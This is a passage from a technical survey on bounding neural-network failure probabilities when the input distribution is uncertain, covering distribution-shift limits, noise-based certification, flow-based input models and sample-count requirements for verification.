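*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) raises the same objection to divergences and uses the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q. If the length of a move is the sum of the absolute changes in x₁ and x₂, the Wasserstein distance between the distribution with independent uniform inputs and the one with equal uniform inputs is 1/3.

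A standard result is that if a function g changes by at most L per unit of distance, its average under Q exceeds its average under P by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between P and Q. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) uses this to limit a network's average loss, taking L from the kind of slope bounds that verifiers already compute.

It does not apply directly to a failure probability, which is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure set. A small extra step solves this. If an input ends up in the failure set after the move, either it started within a distance r of the set or it moved more than r. With a Wasserstein distance of at most w, the second case has probability at most w/r, so for every r above zero

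q ≤ P(input within r of the failure set) + w/r.

In the one-neuron example with independent uniform inputs, the first term is (0.2 + r)²/2. For w = 0.01, the best r is about 0.165, which gives a limit of 0.127.

The exact worst case is a little lower. The shortest moves that cause failures are those that bring the inputs closest to the failure set onto its edge. An average move of 0.01, one hundredth of the input range, is enough to shift all inputs within a distance of about 0.236. This raises the failure probability to 0.095, nearly five times its original value.

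To bound the first term for a larger network, an analyst could run the verifier again with a stricter safety limit. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, an input within r of the failure set has an output of at least 0.8 − Lr. The one-neuron network has L = 1. With L = 100 and the same stricter limit of 0.635, r is only 0.00165 and w/r is about 6, which makes the bound useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Kumar and colleagues note that L is extremely large for deep networks.

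The Wasserstein limit also allows an odd worst case. When the limit is 1/3, the distance needed to include equal inputs, the failure probability can reach 0.61. This is three times the maximum for uniform marginals, because moving inputs toward the failure set changes their marginals as well as their dependence.

### Certifying accuracy with added noise

Kumar and colleagues avoid the large values of L by changing the model so that it adds random noise to each input before passing it to the network. The performance on an input is then an average over its noisy copies. Nearby inputs have nearly the same noisy copies, so their average performance is similar for any network.

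For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a Wasserstein distance of at most w, the accuracy changes by at most

erf( w / (2√2 σ) ),

where erf is the Gaussian error function. If w is a tenth of σ, the accuracy can drop by at most four percentage points. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but usually makes the network less accurate to begin with.

They apply this to changes of colour, hue and brightness in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Distance here means the size of the colour change, so a photograph can change in every pixel and still be only a short distance from the original. The certificate covers only these kinds of change and assumes that the correct label stays the same. For small shifts, the certified accuracy is often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network without the added noise.

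The guarantee is more useful for ordinary accuracy than for rare failures. For a network that fails once in 10,000 inputs, the same small shift would give an upper limit of about 0.04 on the failure probability. Adding noise also changes the model, so the result does not apply to the original network running without noise.

### Optimizing over everything the analyst does not know

The limits above describe uncertainty by one number, a radius. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010), a framework from engineering, starts instead from a list of facts and assumptions. The analyst finds the lowest and highest failure probabilities over all scenarios consistent with the list. The system passes if the highest is acceptable and fails if even the lowest is unacceptable. Otherwise, the available information is not enough to decide.

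Suppose the analyst knows only that the one-neuron network's output lies between 0 and 1 and averages 1/6, as it does for independent uniform inputs. The probability of failure, meaning an output of 0.8 or more, is then at most (1/6)/0.8, or about 0.21, because a higher probability would push the average above 1/6. An output that is always either 0 or 0.8 can reach this maximum, so those two facts can't establish a smaller one. This is enough to pass a system whose acceptable failure probability is 0.25, but a system that allows only 0.1 needs more information.

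*Optimal Bounds on Nonlinear Partial Differential Equations in Model Certification* (2020) restates a form of the problem in which both the input distribution and the system's response may be partly unknown. A trained network is a simpler case because its response is known exactly. The linear programme over grid cells is a small problem of this kind.

The verifiers described so far do not use the framework by name, but some solve related problems. Berrada and colleagues include noise whose exact distribution is unknown, and Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues cover all distributions compatible with imprecise marginals and dependence. Their bounds are valid but may be higher than the optimum because both methods also approximate the network.

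### The same mean and covariance, different results

Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, considers all distributions with a given mean and covariance. The method builds on the semidefinite programs of Fazlyab and colleagues but requires more than a low failure probability. It constrains the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 20%. If the loss is positive exactly when the network fails, and its average over the worst 20% is not positive, then at most 20% of inputs can fail, and the failures cannot be severe enough to outweigh the safe cases among that 20%.

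Kishida proves that for an ellipsoid of fixed shape, the new condition and the older one give exactly the same input region, so the new condition is no less conservative when only the mean and covariance are known. Its advantage is that it also works with other shapes, such as regions with flat sides.

An experiment by Kishida shows how much results can differ between input distributions with the same mean and covariance. Kishida used a network that classifies 64-pixel images of handwritten digits, and drew artificial inputs from six distributions, each with the mean and covariance of the images of the digit 6. The margin is the network's score for 6 minus its highest score for any other digit.

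| Input distribution | Share classified as six | Average margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | 6.45 |
| Normal | 1.000 | 4.28 |
| Lognormal | 0.986 | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 0.985 | 3.83 |
| Power law | 0.973 | 3.94 |
| Student's t | 0.943 | −0.09 |

These results come from sampling and are not certified bounds. An analyst who tested only the normal distribution would have seen no errors, but almost 6% of inputs drawn from the t distribution cause them.

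The last number in the table is a negative average margin in the worst 20% of cases, which seems to violate the certified condition. Kishida set the risk level at 20% and expected the condition to hold for all these distributions. The discrepancy may arise because the condition compares six with each of the other digits separately, while the table uses whichever digit scores highest. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

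### Robots that start in unexpected states

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, want a guarantee for a whole family of distributions without having to prove anything about the system itself. Their systems are simulated robots, such as a walking ant and a humanoid, and the uncertain input is the state in which the robot starts. Each distribution in the family has the form

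(1 − α)P + αQ.

Here P is a mixture of uniform distributions over regions that the algorithm has explored, Q can be any distribution, and the user chooses α between 0 and 1. If P gives a failure probability of p, the failure probability within the family can be as high as (1 − α)p + α, because Q can put all its probability on a failing state. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.0001, this maximum is about 0.0501.

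The algorithm trains three small networks to predict the robot's performance from its starting state. The highest and lowest of the three predictions form a band, which is wide where the networks disagree. Sherlock, a neural network verifier, finds the state where the band is widest. The algorithm then simulates the robot from 200 starting states near that one and retrains the networks. After 20 rounds, Sherlock finds the lowest point of the band over the explored regions. That value, minus a safety margin, is the certified minimum performance.

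The safety margin follows from the training loss, which adds β times the band's width to the squared distance by which the performance falls outside the band. When this loss is at its minimum, the performance overshoots the band by β/2 on average on each side, even under the worst distribution in the family. By Markov's inequality, the overshoot reaches λβ with probability at most 1/(2λ) on each side. A band widened by λβ on each side therefore contains the performance with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, or 95% for λ = 20.

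This proof requires the trained networks to reach the exact minimum of a worst-case loss over the whole family. The networks come from about 4,200 simulated starts, and nobody can confirm that they do. The 95% is therefore less secure than a bound from a verifier that examines every box.

Dutta and colleagues compared the band with conformal prediction on ten robots with between 4 and 47 inputs. Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from the errors on held-out data, and its guarantee assumes that new inputs follow the same distribution as that data. In one test, the new starting states were drawn uniformly from the whole range, while the held-out data came mostly from the explored regions. Conformal prediction then covered between 91% and 100% of the results and fell below its 95% target on six robots. The band covered at least 99% on all ten.

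Wide intervals explain part of that success. For the inverted pendulum, the band was 35 times as wide as the conformal interval, though for the hopper the band was slightly narrower. A robust version of conformal prediction, which allows for distribution shift, also reached 95% on all ten robots at its second-lowest setting. Its user has to know the size of the shift in advance, whereas Dutta and colleagues need only assume that the true distribution belongs to their family of distributions.

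All these tests draw starting states uniformly, and the uniform distribution over the whole range is one of the less demanding distributions in the family. A harder test would choose a Q that favours the states where the robot does worst, because a guarantee for the whole family must also hold for such distributions.

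## Can the input distribution be learned or sampled instead of assumed?

The input distribution can be learned or sampled, but neither method gives a complete proof about real inputs. An analyst can fit a statistical model to recorded inputs and verify the network under that model, but the proof does not cover the difference between the model and reality. The analyst can instead draw independent inputs from the real source and count failures, which requires no formula for the distribution. Certifying a failure probability below 0.0001 at 95% confidence this way takes about 30,000 draws with no failures.

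### Robustness for pairs of likely inputs

Probabilistic robustness, which Mangal and colleagues defined in 2019, presupposes a model of the inputs. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the input distribution, and keep the pair only if they are within a distance δ of each other. The network f is probabilistically robust if

P( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

where the double bars measure distance. In other words, for nearly all close pairs, the output changes by at most k times as much as the input.

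This definition is more sensitive to the input distribution than an ordinary failure probability, because both inputs have to land in the same region. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1. Its output is 0 for inputs up to 0.9, rises linearly to 1 at 0.95 and stays there. The rise has slope 20, so close pairs on it violate the condition for k = 10. If the input is uniform, about 5% of very close pairs lie on the rise. If it is triangular, a single input lands there with probability 1.5%, but only about 0.35% of very close pairs do, because the chance of a close pair landing near a point is proportional to the square of the density there. Switching from uniform to triangular inputs therefore divides the probability for single inputs by 3.3 and the probability for pairs by 14.

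The algorithm that Mangal and colleagues proposed in 2019 runs two copies of the network side by side and works backwards from a violation to a set of polyhedra that contains every violating pair. It then samples inside the polyhedra to estimate their probability. They had not finished implementing the algorithm when they published the paper.

### A generator in front of the network

Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* that assuming a statistical model of the inputs is reasonable because methods for learning one from data have advanced quickly. Their model is a generator, a second network g that turns random noise z into a realistic input, such as an image of a digit. A fitted Bayesian network, like those used in fairness verification, is a simpler model of the same kind.

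The noise variables are independent standard Gaussians, so the generator creates all the dependence between the inputs. This extends the method described earlier for correlated Gaussian inputs, which places a linear map in front of the network. The probability of a box of noise values is still a product of one-dimensional probabilities.

Their algorithm, PROLIP, examines one such box at a time:

1. Calculate the probability that two independent draws of the noise both land in the box.
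2. Use interval arithmetic to enclose everything the generator can produce from the box.
3. Bound how steeply the network f can change on that enclosure.

If the steepness bound is at most k, every pair of inputs from the box satisfies the condition. The paper sketches a search that adds up such boxes until it has a proof, but does not specify how to choose them.

This is far from a full proof in the experiments, which use 100 noise variables and boxes that extend 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 to either side of a random centre. Even the largest box has a probability of at most about 10⁻¹¹⁰, and the probability that both draws land in it is the square of that, so no search could collect enough boxes for a full proof.

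Larger boxes would not help, because the enclosure in step 2 soon covers every possible image. For the digit classifier, the steepness bound is between 11 and 18 for the smallest boxes and 115 for both larger sizes. At those larger sizes, the generator no longer restricts the inputs, so 115 is a worst-case bound. For a large classifier of colour photographs, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁴. The experiments mainly measure how long PROLIP takes on one box and do not prove probabilistic robustness for any network.

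### A model built for verifiers

A flow is a generator that can also run backwards, from an image to the noise that produces it. This lets us calculate the density of any input under the model, which most other generators do not allow. In *VeriFlow* (2026), Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner design a flow that lets a verifier restrict its search to the most likely inputs.

A flow with two inputs shows how it works. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each with the Laplace density ½e^(−|z|), and let

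x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂ + ReLU(z₁).

Subtracting ReLU(x₁) from x₂ inverts the flow. VeriFlow uses layers of this type, with a ReLU network in place of the single ReLU, and combines them with invertible linear maps.

Like the example, VeriFlow is piecewise linear, so a verifier for ReLU networks can process the flow and a ReLU classifier as one network. Each flow also changes volume by the same factor everywhere (1 in the example, which only slides points up or down), so the most likely noise becomes the most likely inputs. A flow that stretched some regions more than others could turn likely noise into unlikely inputs.

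The density of the noise depends only on |z₁| + |z₂|, so the most likely noise fills a diamond, |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ r. Its probability is

1 − (1 + r)e^(−r),

which is 0.95 for r = 4.74 and 0.9999 for r = 11.76. Four linear inequalities describe the diamond exactly, and the flow turns it into the set of most likely inputs. With Gaussian noise, the corresponding set would be a disc, whose curved edge such verifiers cannot represent exactly.

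The verifier then checks whether the network fails anywhere in the set. If the set has probability q under the flow and the network never fails inside it, the failure probability under the flow is at most 1 − q. To certify a failure probability of at most 0.0001, the verifier must therefore prove that the network never fails on a set containing at least 99.99% of the flow's probability. The ellipsoids for inputs with a known mean and covariance work the same way.

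### What the VeriFlow experiments found

In an earlier version of the paper, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) asked whether a digit classifier is always confident when it classifies an image as a 0 or a 9. An ordinary verifier found counterexamples that were meaningless noise. Restricting the search to likely inputs produced counterexamples from within the fitted distribution, which are more informative about the classifier's weaknesses in use.

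Abu Zaid and colleagues check the fit by running real images backwards through the flow and testing whether the resulting noise has the expected distribution. They first test its size, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. For images of the digit 0, the predicted and observed cumulative distributions of this size differ by at most 0.0375, which could easily be due to chance.

The noise fails the tests of its direction. Only about half of the 784 coordinates pass a test for equal numbers of positive and negative values. The paper concludes that the sets of likely inputs have roughly the right probability, but probably also contain images unlike any real digit. The network has to be safe on those images too, which makes a proof harder to find but does not invalidate it.

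The remaining experiment compares running times on a small classifier. Checking robustness over a whole region of zeros took 3.7 seconds, about as long as checking 160 to 170 images one at a time. But the verifier behaved erratically when the flow and the classifier were combined, so Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the intended set with a small box containing less than 1% of it. If that percentage refers to probability, the proof leaves at least 99% of the fitted distribution unchecked. The experiment therefore indicates the running time but provides no useful limit on a failure probability.

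### The error outside the proof

Abu Zaid and colleagues describe their guarantee as a proof of safety over the inputs that the flow identifies as likely. Those inputs may be less likely in reality than under the flow. If the difference between the two distributions were known, the analyst could use the limits in the previous section to bound the real failure probability. In practice, the analyst has only finite data for judging how well the flow fits.

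The score used in training hardly reflects errors in rare regions. A flow learns by maximizing the average log-density of its training data. Suppose a region has a real probability of 0.001, the flow gives it 0.0001, and the fit is otherwise perfect. The flow then underestimates the probability of the region by a factor of ten, but the average log-density is only

0.001 ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014

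lower than that of a perfect model. On the full set of MNIST digits, VeriFlow and an older flow called MACow differ by about 1,140 on the same measure. If the network fails exactly in that region, a certificate of 0.0001 under the flow would be valid while the real failure probability was 0.001.

Direct checks are also limited by the amount of data. The p-value of 0.152 reported for the digit 0 corresponds to a test on roughly 900 images. About 41% of samples of that size would contain no image from a region with probability 0.001. Even if all 900 images fell inside the set of likely inputs, the data would only show, at 95% confidence, that at most about 0.33% of real inputs lie outside it.

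For moderate misfits, Abu Zaid and colleagues suggest recalibration, which adjusts the size of the set until it contains the desired share of held-out data. This works for a share of 95%. For 99.99%, only about one image would fall outside the set even with 10,000 held-out images, which is too few to place the set's boundary reliably.

### Counting failures in real samples

Independent samples from the real source avoid the fitting error because there is no model to fit. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out every p above 0.0001 with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05 when p = 0.0001:

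n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

| Failure probability to certify | Draws needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. Dependence between the inputs does not change them either, because every real draw already reflects it.

A network is also likely to pass only if its true failure probability is well below the limit. If that probability is 0.00005, half the limit, the network has a 22% chance of completing 29,956 draws without a failure. At 0.00001, the chance is 74%. An analyst who wants to allow one failure needs about 47,000 draws and must decide this in advance.

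### SAVER's sample bounds

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) provides a toolbox that calculates how many samples are needed to check a requirement. The toolbox converts each output to its signed distance from the edge of the safe set, negative inside and positive outside. It offers two formulas, and in both, β is the accepted chance of a wrong result, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence.

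**Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality.** This estimates the whole cumulative distribution of the signed distance to within an error e, using

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2e²)

samples. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples. For an error of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, N is about 184 million.

**Scenario optimization.** This finds the largest signed distance in the sample. If it is zero or less, every sample was safe. Otherwise, enlarging the safe set by that distance makes it contain every sample. For a failure probability of at most Δ, the formula is

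N ≥ 1.582 × (ln(1/β) + 1) / Δ

which gives about 63,000 for Δ = 0.0001 at 95% confidence. That is twice the 29,956 above, because the formula also covers harder problems that adjust several quantities at once. The largest of N independent values falls short of the required level with probability at most (1 − Δ)ᴺ, so 29,956 samples are enough here too.

In one of SAVER's examples, a neural network helps steer a small aircraft as it taxis down a runway, using camera images with added Gaussian noise. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline and should be within 1 metre of it after 100 metres, with probability at least 0.9. After 381 simulated runs, the toolbox found that the aircraft did not meet this requirement.

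DKW gave a wider limit of 1.9 metres, and scenario optimization gave 2.25 metres. In the simulation, 90% of runs ended within 1.9 metres, but that estimate can be off by 10 percentage points. The sample therefore supports a probability of only 80% for the 1.9-metre limit, which falls short of the intended guarantee.

The 381 runs took about two hours. At the same speed, 29,956 runs would take six and a half days.

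SAVER accepts samples from any source the user supplies, but in their examples Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues draw the samples from Cauchy and Gaussian distributions that they assumed. Sampling removes the need to assume a distribution only if the samples come from the environment where the network will operate.

### The assumptions in ProCerDCL

*ProCerDCL* (October 2026) states what such a guarantee requires. It checks whether a compiler changes a network's predictions, so a violation is an input on which the original and compiled versions disagree. The inputs must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The violation check must also be repeatable, so that the same input always gives the same result, whatever the program processed before or alongside it.

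Given a threshold θ and a margin η, the tool has three possible verdicts:

- **Yes:** the violation probability is at most θ.
- **No:** it is above θ + η.
- **None:** the evidence is insufficient.

The chance of a wrong yes is at most a chosen limit, normally 1%, and the same applies to a wrong no.

The tool can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but it can require more draws than a test with a fixed number. For θ = 0.0001, its easiest cases took about 129,000 draws, while a fixed-size test would need about 46,000 at 99% confidence, all free of violations. Harder cases took far more. For one photograph classifier, the tool averaged about 1.6 million draws per input image and returned a yes for only 12 of 50 images.

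In a repeatability check, evaluating inputs one at a time instead of in batches changed 4 of 25,088 decisions for one network. That is a fraction of 0.00016, above the threshold of 0.0001, so the verdict applies only to the batch size used in the test.

Most of the experiments draw inputs uniformly from a small ball around one image, and the paper notes that this distribution may not represent the inputs the system receives in use. The paper also allows independent draws, with replacement, from a fixed dataset. This meets the formal assumption, but the result then applies only to the dataset. If a dataset of 10,000 images contains no violation, a million draws from it will contain none either. If those images are themselves independent draws from some source, they support an upper limit of only about 0.0003 on the probability of a violation in that source.

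### When 30,000 frames are only 100 samples

The calculation requires independent samples, though the inputs within each sample can depend on each other, as neighbouring pixels in a video frame do. It is not valid if the samples are consecutive frames, because these are dependent.

At 30 frames per second, a camera records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. Suppose the scene changes every 10 seconds, and the network either fails on every frame of a scene or on none. The recording then contains only 100 independent samples, one per scene. If the network never fails, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is about 0.03, which is 300 times the limit of 0.0001 calculated by treating the frames as independent. A network that fails on 1% of scenes would pass this test 37% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 would take 30,000 scenes without a failure, or 83 hours of recording.

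Keeping one frame per scene helps only if the scenes are independent, but scenes from the same afternoon share the weather, the light and the camera. SAVER's taxiing example avoids this problem by counting each complete run of many images as one sample. The result is a failure probability per run, which is also closer to what an operator wants to know.

The guarantee also fails if the source of the inputs later changes. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.0001 for the original source, but 1% of later inputs come from a new airport where the network fails one time in ten. The overall failure probability rises to about 0.0011, and neither the original sample nor a model fitted to it could have revealed the increase.

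### Comparing the two approaches

| | Fitted model | Independent real samples |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | The model matches the real source, including in rare regions | Draws are independent and the source does not change |
| Costs | Training the model, then verifying it together with the network | About 30,000 runs without failure for 0.0001, and 3 million for 0.000001 |
| Leaves uncertified | The fitting error and any later change in the source | Unnoticed dependence between draws and any later change in the source |

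An analyst can also combine learning and sampling by using a learned flow to choose a fixed set of inputs, then checking whether fresh real inputs fall inside it. If a verifier proves that the network never fails inside the set, the real failure probability is at most the probability that a real input falls outside it. For example, if 29,956 independent real inputs all fall inside the set, the failure probability is at most 0.0001 with 95% confidence, even if the flow fits the data poorly.

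For a single network, this takes as many samples as testing the network itself. But the sampling result doesn't depend on the network, so as long as the input source stays the same, it also applies without new samples to any later network that a verifier proves safe on that set. The proof is the difficult part because it would have to cover nearly all real inputs.
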